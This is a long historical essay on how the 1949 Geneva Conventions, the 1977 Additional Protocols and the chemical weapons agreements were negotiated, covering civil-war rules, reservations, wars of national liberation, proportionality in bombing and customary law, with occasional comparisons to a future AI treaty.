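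Then the bloc stayed away from the Stockholm conference of August 1948, where Red Cross societies and governments were to approve the ICRC's drafts. Bulgaria said it did not attend because Franco's Spain had been invited. The president of the Soviet Red Cross also complained, in a letter to the Swedish organisers, that the ICRC had never protested against the killing of communists in the Greek civil war. But three Soviet observers were in Stockholm for a parallel meeting, and the French diplomat Albert Lamarle talked to them in the corridors. Ben-Nun thinks Lamarle convinced them that the ICRC could do so little in Greece because no treaty gave it a right to act in civil wars, and that this is why Soviet delegates later backed such a right in Geneva. This explanation relies heavily on one conversation, which Lamarle himself reported.

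On the night of 15 April 1949, only six days before the conference opened, a Soviet deputy foreign minister announced that the party's Central Committee had agreed to take part. Ukraine and Belorussia sent their own delegations, which gave Moscow three votes. France had spent two years trying to persuade the Soviets to attend. An older explanation attributes their attendance to the easing of the Berlin blockade, which fits the timing but leaves out the French effort.

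The Soviet delegates in Geneva worked surprisingly closely with the ICRC, according to van Dijk's article *The Great Humanitarian* (2019). They supported limits on colonial warfare and on inhumane treatment. But they opposed strong enforcement, including visits to detainees by the ICRC and by Protecting Powers (neutral states that look after one side's nationals in enemy hands), because inspectors might have asked to see the Gulag. American and Soviet delegates sometimes voted for each other's proposals, and the French often cooperated with the Soviets behind the scenes.

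### Common Article 3

Delegates disagreed most about wars within a single state. Common Article 3 was the first treaty rule to limit how a government could treat rebels on its own territory.

The proposal changed several times before the 1949 conference. In 1946 the national Red Cross societies recommended that both sides in a civil war apply the conventions in full unless one of them expressly refused. In 1947 government experts reduced this to a duty for a government to apply only the conventions' principles, and only if the rebels did the same. Lamarle reported that the British thought even such ideas "perhaps applicable in 20 years". The ICRC's draft of 1948 dropped the condition about the rebels' conduct and named colonial conflicts among the wars it covered. The Stockholm conference removed the examples but kept the obligation on both sides, and delegates in Geneva started from this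 text.

A loose group of small European and Latin American countries, with the Spanish Civil War in mind, was ready to accept the article. Britain and France led the opposition. Both had restless colonies, France was fragile at home, and Britain was also concerned about Northern Ireland. They argued that the article would encourage and protect rebellion. Mantilla (2020), a political scientist who worked through the archives of several countries, finds that this argument alarmed few other governments. The Soviet bloc supported the article fiercely and mocked the two empires for opposing it. British and French officials saw the hypocrisy, since Soviet forces were crushing anti-communist insurgents in western Ukraine and the Baltic at the time, but pointing it out did not help them.

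The histories seem to disagree about France's role. In Ben-Nun's book, French diplomats champion protection for partisans and in civil wars from 1947 onwards, while in Mantilla's they arrive in Geneva opposed to it. Both are probably right, because Ben-Nun's evidence comes largely from foreign ministry officials who were thinking about the Resistance, and by 1949 the government also had to think about Indochina.

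Mantilla calls what happened next forum isolation. A government is nearly alone in a public meeting in defending a position that looks inhumane, and its embarrassment grows until it gives way. By his account, newspaper coverage of the conference added to the embarrassment. The British and French governments gave their delegations more flexible instructions. The delegates then reasoned that taking over the drafting would let them both escape the criticism and protect their security interests. They became the treaty article's leading drafters, and *Forum Isolation* (2018) concludes that they deliberately inserted ambiguous language.

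The committee could limit the article either by defining civil war narrowly and applying the full Conventions to it, or by leaving civil war undefined and applying only a few basic rules. Delegates tried but failed to agree on a definition, so they chose the second option. The final text applies to any "armed conflict not of an international character" on a party's territory. It forbids both sides to kill, torture, humiliate or take hostage anyone who is not fighting or has stopped fighting, and it forbids sentences without a proper trial. Both sides must care for the wounded, and the ICRC may offer its services. Applying the article does not change the legal status of the parties, so a government can obey it without recognising the rebels.

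The meaning of "taking of hostages" is clear, but the article leaves open whether a given outbreak of violence is an armed conflict at all, and the government fighting the rebels is the first to decide. A state still has some duty when a treaty is vague about how much care to take, but vagueness about when the treaty applies can leave it with none. An AI treaty would have the same problem if it set strict rules for "advanced" models and let each government decide which of its models counted.

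Pictet read the missing definition differently. His *Commentary* praises the delegates for giving up on a definition, because any list of conditions would have let governments argue that their war did not meet them, and he wanted the article to apply as widely as possible. The ICRC therefore saw the wording as a way to stop governments from avoiding the article, whereas Mantilla's British and French delegates valued it as an escape route. Both sides could vote for it, which makes it as clear an example of an incompletely theorised agreement as the conference offers, except that one side was counting on the disagreement to reappear later.

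Governments at the time noticed the gap. When Portugal signed the Conventions, it declared that nobody had defined such a conflict or said when a rebellion becomes a civil war. It reserved the right not to apply the article where it conflicted with Portuguese law, but later dropped the reservation.

Like the empires, Burma opposed the article. It had been independent for little more than a year and was fighting communist and Karen rebels. Its delegate, General Oung, argued that international law should not govern a state's internal affairs and that the article would encourage insurgents. He moved to delete it, and Burma also proposed a secret ballot. The Soviet delegates objected to the secrecy, while Britain and the United States supported it. These positions make sense if Mantilla is right about embarrassment, because nobody can embarrass a delegate over a secret vote.

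The article passed by 34 votes to 12, with one abstention. *The Great Humanitarian* confirms only Canada and the Netherlands, which was still fighting in Indonesia, as supporters of Burma's motion. It names Australia, New Zealand, Belgium, Spain, Portugal and at least one Asian delegation as likely supporters. The ballot was secret, and the votes of Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union remain uncertain. Britain and France drafted the article and spoke for it, but nobody can show that they voted for it, so the end of Mantilla's account is unconfirmed.

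Lovat's *Negotiating Civil War* offers a rival explanation of why they changed position. Lovat accepts that delegations weighed the symbolic costs of their positions, but thinks they reached the outcome largely through argument on principle and "moral and technical persuasion". Mantilla denies that British and French views really changed, and the delegates' private reasoning about keeping their security interests safe supports Mantilla on those two governments. Persuasion may describe the uncommitted delegations better, since they had less at stake either way.

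Mantilla reports that Britain, France and many other states soon used the article's ambiguous wording to avoid applying it to their own conflicts, which they called "troubles", "disturbances" or "terrorism". He names Kenya, Aden and Algeria. Kenya is the weakest of these cases, because Britain did not ratify the Conventions until 1957, when most of the fighting there was over. France had ratified in 1951, three years before the Algerian war began, and for years it described that war as an operation to restore order.

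Clearer wording would not necessarily have protected more people. With a precise definition, the article might have lost its majority, or governments might have set the threshold so high that no colonial revolt met it. The vague article also remained in force after the governments that drafted it had left power, and in 1994 the statute of the UN tribunal for Rwanda gave judges the power to try individuals for violating it.

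Mantilla hopes that diplomats working on newer subjects such as drones and cyberwarfare will learn from this history, but they may not have the conditions that forum isolation depended on. The 1949 conference decided by vote, so Britain and France faced defeat as well as embarrassment. In talks that work by consensus, such as the UN's talks on autonomous weapons, an isolated state can accept the embarrassment and block the text.

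### Reciprocity and reprisals

Older treaties on land war made reciprocity a legal condition. The Hague Convention of 1907 applied only if every state in the war was a party, so in principle one small ally that had not joined released everybody. The 1929 Geneva Conventions ended this rule, and the 1949 Conventions went further. Parties at war with each other must apply the Conventions between themselves even if some of their allies have not joined. They must also apply them to an enemy that has not joined, if that enemy accepts and applies the rules. This partly answers the German excuse about Soviet prisoners, but an enemy that refuses the Conventions still gains no rights under them. If a state withdraws during a war, its withdrawal takes effect only after peace.

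Common Article 3 moved furthest from reciprocity. The experts of 1947 had wanted to free a government from its duties if the rebels broke theirs, but the final article has no such condition. It is the conference result that is hardest to explain by self-interest alone.

The ban on reprisals, which are violations meant to stop an enemy's own violations, completed the change. The 1929 convention had already banned reprisals against prisoners of war. The 1949 Conventions extended the ban to the wounded and sick, the shipwrecked, medical staff, and civilians in enemy hands, along with their property. Occupying forces in the Second World War had shot villagers in response to partisan attacks and called this lawful retaliation, and the new convention on civilians removed that defence.

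By giving up reprisals, states gave up one of the few means of enforcement they control themselves in wartime. The delegates offered two substitutes, criminal law and outside visits to camps. Under the criminal provisions, every party must search for people accused of "grave breaches", such as wilful killing or torture of protected persons, and either try them or hand them over to another state that will. Van Dijk thinks these provisions could have been much stronger, and he notes that even some survivors of Nazi persecution opposed new enforcement rules.

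The ban also had a large gap, because it covered only people the enemy already held. A government whose cities were attacked could still bomb the other side's cities in reply. Reciprocity remained a practical motive wherever both sides held prisoners.

### Reservations

The delegates voted on disputed articles, and states that lost a vote could sign with a reservation. The best-known reservation concerns Article 85 of the convention on prisoners of war, under which prisoners keep the convention's protection even if their captors convict them of crimes committed before capture. Soviet delegates thought this far too generous to war criminals so soon after Nuremberg. The Soviet Union declared that it would treat prisoners convicted of war crimes or crimes against humanity like any other convicts in its prisons.

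The exception can be broader than it sounds, depending on how the captor's courts define a war crime and how fair their trials are. North Vietnam joined the conventions in 1957 with a similar reservation. In the 1960s it called captured American pilots war criminals and denied them prisoner-of-war status, although it never put them on trial.

Western states wanted an exception of their own. Georg Cohn, head of the Danish delegation, campaigned against the death penalty in occupied territory. The civilian convention allows an occupier to impose it only for spying, serious sabotage or intentional killing, and only if the offence carried the death penalty under local law before the occupation began. Britain and the United States objected that a government facing invasion could abolish the death penalty in its last days and so protect its saboteurs. Both reserved the right to ignore the local-law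 condition, as did several other states, including Canada and the Netherlands. Britain and the Netherlands later withdrew their reservations, but the American one still stands.

Other reservations concerned outside supervision. Yugoslavia, which had sent only two observers to the conference, signed with reservations about the role of humanitarian organisations such as the ICRC. The Soviet Union said that a captor could not hand the protection of prisoners to a neutral state or a humanitarian organisation unless the prisoners' own government consented.

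Reservations seem to have been the concession that brought in states that had lost a vote. France ratified in 1951, the Soviet Union in 1954, the United States in 1955 and Britain in 1957. Nobody can prove that the Soviet Union or the United States would have stayed out otherwise, but both had fought these articles in committee, and the United States had considered rejecting the civilian convention partly because of the death penalty rules. The concession seems fairly small, because each reservation removed only part of one article and the states did not have to agree on a weaker text for everybody. The reservations reduced protection for particular people, such as a prisoner facing a Soviet court, without weakening the treaty as a whole.

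### What the delegates left out

A reservation could not add a missing rule, and the largest omission was a rule on bombing. Pictet and his colleague René-Jean Wilhelm wanted rules against indiscriminate air attack. The Nuremberg court had said nothing about the bombing of cities, and Pictet feared that another silence would undermine the idea of protecting civilians. Max Huber and other senior colleagues expected furious resistance from Britain and the United States, and van Dijk describes how they had the question taken off the drafting agenda. He blames a group of Western drafters for keeping it off. The civilian convention protects hospitals from attack and lets the warring sides agree on safety zones, but it does not forbid an air force to destroy a city block by block.

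The drafters passed over blockade in much the same way. The convention requires states to let through certain relief supplies, including medical goods and food for small children, but only if the blockading state is satisfied that they will not help the enemy, so starvation remained a lawful weapon under some conditions. Nuclear weapons do not appear in the text, an omission for which women publicly criticised the male delegates at the time.

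The conventions also left gaps in whom they protected. Partisans count as prisoners of war only if they belong to one of the warring states, have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign, carry their weapons openly and obey the laws of war. Few guerrillas fighting a colonial army could meet these conditions. The drafters considered naming stateless persons as a protected group and explicitly outlawing "mental torture", but did neither. The list of protected civilians in the ICRC's *The origins of the 1949 Geneva Conventions* (2017) includes foreigners in a warring country and people under occupation, but not a government's own citizens, because the ICRC had dropped the idea of covering them.

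Each omitted rule would have constrained a state that could walk out of the negotiations. The interest explanation fits this pattern well but fits the timing less well, because the ICRC gave up some of these proposals before any government had formally rejected them, based on what it expected the great powers to say. After the conference, the ICRC returned to the subject of bombing and published draft rules in 1956, but governments did not pursue them.

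## The records of the 1974–1977 conference on the Additional Protocols

For more than a decade, governments ignored the ICRC's 1956 rules on bombing. The pressure that revived the subject came largely from the United Nations, where newly independent states were becoming the majority. In 1968 a UN human rights conference in Tehran asked for better rules on armed conflict. The French version of its resolution referred to one Geneva Convention of 1949, when there were four. Bugnion, in *Adoption of the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977* (2018), takes this as a sign of how little diplomats then knew about the laws of war. The ICRC wrote two draft protocols, and in February 1974 the Swiss government opened a conference on them in Geneva. It met for four sessions, each lasting five to twelve weeks, and finished in June 1977. Switzerland invited 155 states to the last session, whereas 59 had taken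 part in the 1949 conference. About a dozen liberation movements also attended, without a vote.

In *The 1977 Protocols*, the ICRC lawyer Kosirnik (1997) argues that the conference took four years, compared with four months in 1949, because its delegates had to write rules of combat during decolonisation and the Cold War. The delegates of 1949, he says, had left those rules out and agreed naturally on the main evils. His explanation is convincing for the 1970s, but van Dijk's archival research shows that agreement in 1949 came much less naturally.

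The Swiss Federal Political Department published the *Official Records of the Diplomatic Conference* in seventeen volumes in 1978. They cover the speeches much better than the bargaining, because in 1977 one of the main committees sent amendments to working groups that kept no minutes. Many of the speeches are "explanations of vote", which delegates gave with an audience in mind. Mantilla's *From treaty to custom* (2024) quotes confidential reports by the American, British and French delegations and by the ICRC, which give a better view of private opinions. Nobody has published comparable reports from Algiers or Hanoi, so the private record covers mainly the Western side.

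### Wars of national liberation

Colonial powers had treated wars of independence as internal affairs, so at most Common Article 3 applied, and a captured rebel could face trial for murder or treason. Article 1(4) of Protocol I changed this by classing as international those wars in which a people exercising its right to self-determination fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime. The Geneva Conventions apply in full to these wars, including the rules on prisoners of war.

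The dispute over this paragraph dominated the first session. Mauritania's president, Mokhtar Ould Dada, came to the opening to call for recognition of "freedom fighters". On 22 March 1974 the responsible committee adopted the paragraph by 70 votes to 21, with 13 abstentions.

According to the Federal Political Department's minutes, the full conference voted on Article 1 on 23 May 1977. Israel's delegate, Hess, said he could accept the first three paragraphs and asked for a separate vote on the fourth. Algeria wanted any vote to be by roll-call. Mexico insisted on a single vote on the whole article, and the conference rejected Israel's request. The head of the American delegation, George Aldrich, then asked whether the delegates could adopt the article by consensus, but Hess still wanted a vote. The article passed by 87 votes to 1, with Israel against and 11 abstentions: the United States,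 Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Italy, Japan, Ireland, Spain, Guatemala and Monaco.

The 21 votes against in committee and the single vote against in plenary were on different questions. The committee voted on the disputed fourth paragraph alone, whereas the plenary voted on the whole article. Nobody opposed the other paragraphs, so abstaining was the natural choice for a government that still disliked the fourth. Britain voted against in 1974 and abstained in 1977. Its delegate said that it would have abstained on the paragraph alone as well, so its position had shifted somewhat. Italy's delegate said that its reasons had not changed since the committee stage. Governments like these had stopped resisting without being persuaded, which fits social pressure better than a growth of shared belief. Algeria's roll-call probably added to the pressure, whereas Burma's secret ballot in 1949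 had relieved it.

Some of the 87 states that voted for the article also risked little by doing so. India, Iran, Pakistan and Turkey never joined the Protocol. Portugal had been fighting independence movements in Africa when the conference opened, but it had given up its African colonies by the time of the vote.

### The moral case on each side

The Egyptian lawyer Georges Abi-Saab made the most careful case for the paragraph. He argued that every state already accepted self-determination as a legal right, so the conference was only bringing the written laws of war into line with the rest of international law. He said that states readily accepted humanitarian principles in the abstract, but it was difficult to get them to apply those principles to particular cases. Naming the wars in question, he argued, would remove one way of evading the principles.

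This legal argument rested on a moral one. The ICRC wrote in a private assessment of the conference, which Mantilla found in its archive, that Third World countries saw liberation from colonialism and racism as itself a fundamental humanitarian principle. On this view, the law had never been neutral, because it protected an occupier's captured soldiers while letting the occupier hang its opponents.

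The opponents held that the laws of war must apply equally, whatever either side is fighting for. Britain's delegate, Freeland, called it a regrettable innovation to let the motives behind a conflict determine which rules apply. Hess said that the law should cover the just and the unjust alike, since states disagree about who is the aggressor and who is the victim. Völkerrechtsblog's *We're not talkin' bout a revolution* quotes Hess accusing the conference of reviving "the spectre of the 'just war' theory", with different rules for different parties. Hess also predicted that the paragraph would never operate, because a government would first have to admit that it was colonial, alien or racist.

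Once Article 1(4) applies, both sides have the same duties, and a liberation fighter who kills prisoners commits a war crime like anyone else. The complaint about different rules for different parties therefore does not fit the text well. Freeland's objection is harder to answer. Two rebellions could use the same weapons and tactics, yet one could fall under the full Conventions because it aims to expel a colonial power, and the other under much more limited rules because it aims to overthrow a local dictator. Abi-Saab's side could reply that the old dividing line was no more neutral, since it depended on an empire's own claim that the colony was part of its territory.

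Hess's prediction has held up fairly well. Israel never joined, and South Africa joined only in 1995, after apartheid ended. In 2015, the Swiss government recorded a liberation movement's formal acceptance of the rules for the first time. The movement was the Polisario Front of Western Sahara, and its opponent, Morocco, objected.

### Article 44: when a guerrilla must look like a soldier

Most guerrillas could not meet the 1949 conditions for prisoner-of-war status, which included wearing a fixed sign. Article 44 of Protocol I, numbered 42 in the drafts, loosened those conditions. Its key third paragraph contains a rule, an exception and a condition on the exception.

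The rule requires fighters to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are attacking or preparing an attack, so between operations they may look like anybody else. The article makes an exception for situations in which a fighter cannot do so "owing to the nature of the hostilities", but it doesn't list them. Greece's delegate thought these situations were quite exceptional and would arise in occupied territory and in the liberation wars of Article 1(4). The Swiss delegate, Bindschedler, pointed out that the article applied to every international war, even one between imperialist powers, and that each side could decide for itself when the exception arose. Uganda's delegate considered the exception the whole purpose of the article, since making fighters in these situations distinguish themselves like regular troops would amount to asking them to surrender.

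To rely on the exception, a fighter must carry his weapons openly during each engagement and while he is visible to the enemy in a "military deployment" before the attack. Italy read "deployment" as any movement towards the place from which the attack would start. Australia read it much the same way but complained that the word was imprecise. A guerrilla commander could take it to mean only the last moments, when the fighters move into their firing positions.

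Under the fourth paragraph, fighters who break the condition lose the status of prisoners of war but must receive equivalent protection. Suppose a fighter walks through a town with a rifle under his coat, takes it out at the last corner and shoots at a checkpoint, where soldiers capture him. On the Australian reading, he broke the condition if the soldiers could see him on the way with the rifle hidden. On the narrower reading, he kept it. Either way, his captors must house, feed and try him by the standards for prisoners of war, but they may prosecute him for the shooting itself only if he broke the condition. The Australian delegate complained that this risk of prosecution was the only incentive left to obey, because captured fighters would otherwise be treated so similarly.

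Nigeria's delegate called the text "free of ambiguities". Bindschedler said that it was too imprecise to be a rule of law and that everyone was interpreting it as they thought fit. A large majority adopted the article, while Switzerland, Argentina, Australia, New Zealand and Britain abstained. Algeria's delegate, Abada, replied that critics who now found the wording vague had had three sessions to offer something better. That is a fair complaint, but it does not settle what "deployment" means. Kosirnik thinks that the supporters, who called the change realistic, and the critics, who feared for civilians, both had a point.

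Abada especially thanked Aldrich, who reported for the committee, and Van Luu, the head of the Vietnamese delegation, for the compromise. Their countries had fought each other until 1973, the year before the conference opened. Both could accept a text that kept combatants' general duty to distinguish themselves from civilians and left the exception open. They probably could not have agreed on a list of the situations it covered.

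### Articles 51 and 57: "excessive" harm to civilians

The same conference wrote the rules on bombing that were missing in 1949. Article 51 forbids attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The article gives no ratio, and no body has the job of setting one. Article 57 lists the steps planners must take before an attack.

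The surrounding words narrow the question, leaving only "excessive" entirely to judgement. "Expected" and "anticipated" mean that the test depends on what the attacker could foresee, so an unforeseen disaster does not by itself make an attack unlawful. "Concrete and direct" excludes vague hopes, such as breaking the enemy's morale.

A hypothetical case shows how the parts work together. An army stores artillery shells in a depot beside a town, and its enemy has three ways to bomb the depot.

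| Plan | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the depot |
|---|---|---|
| One large bomb at noon | 40 | 95% |
| Two small guided bombs at noon | 12 | 90% |
| Two small guided bombs at 3 a.m. | 3 | 80% |

The attacker must first do everything feasible to check that the building holds shells. It must then take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to minimize civilian deaths. If the shells will stay there for a few days, the large bomb is very hard to defend. Attacking at 3 a.m., and again the next night if the first raid fails, gives a 96% chance of success (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and 3.6 expected deaths (3 + 0.2 × 3). That is slightly more reliable than the large bomb and kills about a tenth as many people on average.

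Now suppose the shells will leave for the front this afternoon, so waiting for night is no longer feasible, and the best remaining plan is expected to kill twelve civilians. A commander losing thirty soldiers a day to the guns that fire these shells will say that twelve deaths are not excessive. The town's mayor, who knows the enemy can replace the shells within two days, will disagree. The article's wording doesn't show that either of them is wrong.

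Three more duties could change the decision. The attacker must give an effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and here a warning would probably let the enemy move the shells. If a railway bridge outside the town offered a similar military advantage at less risk to civilians, the attacker would have to choose the bridge. If refugees stopped beside the depot, raising the expected civilian deaths to a clearly excessive number, the pilots would have to call off the attack.

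Weaker states could read these articles as the first treaty rule to prohibit attacks on legitimate targets if too many civilians would die. Mantilla lists detailed combat rules like these among the things that African and Asian states wanted and got. States with large air forces could read the same articles as confirmation that some civilian deaths are lawful and that the attacker makes the first estimate. Even so, British officials privately wondered whether the limits were too strict to be realistic.

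This vagueness did less damage than the missing definition in Common Article 3, because Articles 51 and 57 require the attacker to check targets, choose methods that limit civilian harm and warn civilians, whatever "excessive" means. In the example, these steps rule out the worst plan before anyone has to argue about the term. An agreement on advanced AI that required "reasonable" safeguards would probably also depend on a list of specific steps alongside that standard.

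### How Protocol II lost most of its text

The ICRC had wanted similar rules for international and civil wars, but government experts had resisted this in 1971 because they did not want to give rebels the same rights and duties as an enemy state's army. The committees still worked through a long draft of Protocol II, the treaty on civil wars, discussing it in all or part of 77 meetings, according to *Adoption of the Additional Protocols of 8 June 1977*.

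In the last weeks Pakistan presented a much shorter draft, and the plenary went through it in six meetings. According to Kosirnik, this final round removed most of the rules on combat, relief and medical work, along with the enforcement mechanisms. The delegates kept the ban on attacking civilians, the protection of food and water supplies, limits on moving people by force, and guarantees for prisoners and defendants. Protocol II has 28 articles, compared with 102 in Protocol I. It applies only if the rebels are under responsible command and hold enough territory to mount sustained operations, which excludes many civil wars.

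Hardly any delegation was willing to hold out for the longer text. According to Mantilla, Western and Third World delegations had agreed on the cuts privately. After four sessions most delegates wanted to go home, and the Swiss government and the ICRC had been dreading a fifth. A further conference on civil wars alone would not have won majority support.

The deeper reason was that the newly independent states already had what they wanted. Kosirnik says that once Protocol I had dealt with wars of liberation, few still argued for full rules for civil wars. Mantilla's 2014 paper, *The Political Origins of the 1977 Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions*, describes the same coalition of Third World and socialist states forcing through the liberation clause and weakening the rules for other internal wars, which many of its members were then fighting. Former colonies were now resisting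 rules for civil wars much as the colonial empires had in 1949. The ICRC remarked in its private assessment that Protocol II showed how far states were willing to give up "their absolute right to do as they please" at home.

Many delegates sincerely believed the moral argument for liberation, and some had fought in wars of liberation. But they limited the category to wars against colonial, alien and racist rulers, and few of the governments that voted for it expected to be described that way. The explanation based on states' interests predicts this boundary quite well.

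### What the delegations told their own governments

The conference adopted both Protocols by consensus on 8 June 1977. Kosirnik recalls little criticism at the time and says most observers found the texts positive and realistic, but the confidential reports Mantilla quotes are gloomier.

The French delegation wrote of "humanitarian texts masking deep disagreement" about the value and even the content of the new law, and said that the consensus was reached under pressure. It found Protocol I detailed but confusing, and described Protocol II as a few general principles next to remnants of an older text that had lost its core. British officials wrote that both their hopes and their fears had come true. They saw an important advance in protecting civilians, but thought the liberation clause and the treatment of captured irregulars had breached the principle of equal application. The American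 delegation reported success "beyond our expectations" in developing the law, but also had considerable misgivings. It complained that radical states led the developing majority, and concluded that at future conferences the United States should be visibly able to do without an agreement.

Delegates writing home had a motive to stress how hard the talks had been, since that excused their concessions. Still, in their reports, the American and British delegates approved of much of the text but distrusted the way the conference had produced it. The French expressed the same distrust without the approval. Mantilla thinks the Afro-Asian states left the most satisfied.

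The ICRC judged the Protocols the most anyone could have achieved. It regretted the heavy, ambiguous wording, the requirement that a state consent before relief could enter, and the loss of a clause that would have barred reservations to certain fundamental provisions. But it did not regret including the liberation clause, which it called the best way to show Third World countries that "humanitarian law is now theirs" and no longer something Westerners had written to Western norms.

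Membership partly supports this. Kosirnik's survey of the parties in October 1997 found that participation in Africa was among the highest in the world, with Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan the notable exceptions, and that every South American country had joined. Asia, which also had many newly independent states, had the most countries outside the Protocols. Kosirnik could not say why, though states involved in a conflict were generally reluctant to join.

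### Refusals, understandings and reprisals

Ratification was slow. By the end of 1982, Protocol I had 27 parties and Protocol II had 23. By October 1997, Protocol I had 148 and Protocol II had 140.

The largest loss was the United States, which signed both Protocols under President Carter but has ratified neither. In 1987 President Reagan asked the Senate to ratify Protocol II but rejected Protocol I. Mantilla found a letter in which a British diplomat in Washington reported that the arguments about national liberation had driven the decision, and that senior American officials cared less about the articles on protecting civilians. If so, the majority lost the strongest military power over a clause that hardly ever operated, though this probably overstates the clause's effect, because Carter's government had signed with it in place and American objections grew after Reagan took office.

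The Reagan administration also tried to persuade Britain, France and West Germany to stay out. It offered them an alternative declaration of selected principles that left out the liberation clause, the ban on reprisals against civilians, and the special protection for dams and nuclear plants. British officials reported in 1986 that the Americans wanted to warn the world against outvoting the major powers. None of the three governments endorsed the declaration.

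Britain ratified Protocol I in 1998 with a long statement of interpretation that answered several questions the delegates had left open. It declared that "deployment" in Article 44 means any movement towards the place from which an attack will start, and that the exception for guerrillas can arise only in occupied territory or in liberation wars. It also said it would measure military advantage by the attack as a whole, not by isolated parts of it. In the example above, a commander could then count the depot's place in a wider operation, which would make more civilian deaths acceptable. Britain added that the new rules did not affect nuclear weapons. Algeria and Nigeria had announced in 1977 that they would accept no reservations to Article 44, but the conference had dropped the clause on reservations, and a statement of interpretation can have much the same effect as a reservation.

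The ban on reprisals was a separate grievance. Protocol I extended the 1949 ban, which covered only people in enemy hands, to civilians in general. Kosirnik thinks that most of the weighty objections to the Protocol were political or ideological, but he treats this one as an exception. Britain's statement in effect took back part of the ban. If an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, Britain claims the right to respond with measures that the Protocol otherwise forbids. It may do so only to make the enemy stop, after a formal warning and by a decision at the highest level of government. Britain's acceptance of these rules therefore depends on reciprocity.

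France ratified Protocol II in 1984 but joined Protocol I only in 2001. Its main objection to Protocol I concerned nuclear weapons. In Mantilla's account, its worries about defence and decolonisation had eased by the time it joined.

### From treaties to customary law

Governments have since adopted only one more protocol to the Geneva Conventions, the short one that created the red crystal in 2005. Mantilla attributes this to a split between military power and votes, borrowing the term "power-outcome decoupling." In 1949 the states with the strongest armies had also led the majority. In the 1970s each state still had one vote, but the majority could now write rules that the strongest military states disliked, and those states could refuse to accept them. People on several sides of the dispute then turned to customary law, which develops without a conference.

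At a workshop in Washington in 1987, American officials announced which parts of the Protocols they regarded, or wanted others to regard, as custom. They were happy to include most of Protocol II but wanted to leave out the liberation clause. Two lawyers who had advised governments during the negotiations had more ambitious aims. Antonio Cassese, from the Italian delegation, wrote in 1979 that the Protocols gave nobody the authority to interpret them, which left forward-looking jurists plenty of room to do so. Theodor Meron, who had advised Israel, complained in 1995 that consensus let a few stubborn governments block better rules. A few governments have since done this in the UN's talks on autonomous weapons.

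In October 1995 the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, with Cassese presiding, ruled in the case of Duško Tadić that customary law made serious violations in civil wars punishable as war crimes. It also defined an armed conflict to include "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised groups, or between such groups. The delegates of 1949 had failed to agree on such a definition.

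Yves Sandoz, a director at the ICRC, feared that a new treaty conference would let governments weaken the existing rules. In 1995 a Red Cross conference that included governments asked the ICRC for a report on customary law, and the record shows only one state, unnamed, opposing the idea. Experts spent ten years collecting military manuals, court decisions and official statements from nearly fifty countries. The resulting study, published in 2005, listed 161 rules and found about nine in ten of them binding in civil wars as well as international ones. It thereby recovered much of what the delegates had cut from Protocol II in 1977. The study avoided the liberation clause and did not present a general ban on reprisals against civilians as custom, leaving aside two of the points that had most divided the conference.

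This route depends on decades of state practice that lawyers can collect, and governments have hardly begun to develop any on advanced AI. It also leaves unclear what states have agreed to. The United States criticised the study's methods in 2006, Israel also objected, a handful of states referred to it approvingly, and most said nothing. Mantilla thinks the silence could mean acceptance or inattention. It could also be a calculated choice to stay free to dispute a rule later without looking inhumane now.

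## The records of the chemical weapons negotiations, 1925 to 1992

When Britain joined Protocol I, it kept a right of reprisal against an enemy that attacked its civilians. For most of the twentieth century, governments promised not to use poison gas, but many kept a similar right by adding that the promise would lapse if an enemy used it first.

### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

At The Hague in 1899, states banned projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating gas. In its first big chlorine attack, at Ypres in April 1915, Germany released the gas from cylinders. The former diplomat Ian Kenyon points out in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* that this did not technically breach the ban, because the gas was not fired in projectiles. All the armies soon used gas shells anyway. Bernauer (1990), in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide for the UN's disarmament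 research institute, puts the war's gas casualties at about 1.3 million, including some 100,000 deaths.

At a League of Nations conference on the arms trade in 1925, the United States proposed a ban on exporting chemical weapons. Many states objected that this would favour countries that already had the weapons or could make them. Many also refused to ban production. So the delegates agreed to ban use, extended the ban to biological weapons at Poland's suggestion, and adopted it on 17 June as the Geneva Protocol.

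The 1925 Geneva Protocol lets states develop, make and store gas, and it provides no inspectors. Some 40 states joined with reservations that kept the right to answer a gas attack in kind, and some of these limited the promise not to use gas to enemies who were also parties. Most governments therefore came to regard the Protocol as a promise not to use gas first. The United States did not ratify it until 1975, although its president had reaffirmed in 1969 that the country would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons.

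Moral revulsion helps explain why governments wanted the rule and why they were embarrassed to break it. Italy, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1928, dropped mustard gas from aircraft in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Its government first denied this, then called it a lawful reprisal for Ethiopian violations, which suggests that it cared about foreign opinion.

Fear of retaliation explains better than revulsion alone why the victims of gas attacks were mostly people who could not hit back or protect themselves. Ethiopia could not reply in kind, and neither could China, where Japan used gas from 1937. In the Second World War the great powers built up large stocks of gas but hardly used them on each other. Kenyon attributes this mainly to fear of retaliation, especially against badly protected civilians. Roosevelt and Hitler also disliked the idea of using gas first, and gas did not suit fast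 armoured warfare, for which generals preferred to fill their lorries with high explosive. In the 1980s Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran, which could give modern protective equipment to only a small part of its front line, and then against its own Kurdish civilians at Halabja.

### From the late 1960s to the deadline of 1992

Diplomats in Geneva resumed discussing chemical weapons in 1968, partly because the United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, and the Soviet bloc resisted the idea until 1971. Western governments argued that a biological treaty could work without inspectors because biological weapons had little military value, but that a chemical treaty could not. Bernauer is sceptical of this argument, since the generals also thought chemical weapons useful and were reluctant to give them up.

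For the next fifteen years the main dispute was over inspection. A 1972 Soviet-bloc draft copied the biological weapons treaty and had no inspectors. Western states demanded on-site inspections, which the Soviet side called a cover for spying. Private talks between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1976 to 1980 produced some agreement, including on a ten-year period for destroying stocks.

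From 1984 the negotiators worked on a "rolling text". They left agreed wording unmarked, put rival versions in square brackets and recorded objections in footnotes. Historians can therefore follow rejected wording from year to year, which the edited minutes of 1949 rarely allow. But the official papers contain few of the delegates' instructions from home, so it is easier to tell what a government wanted than why.

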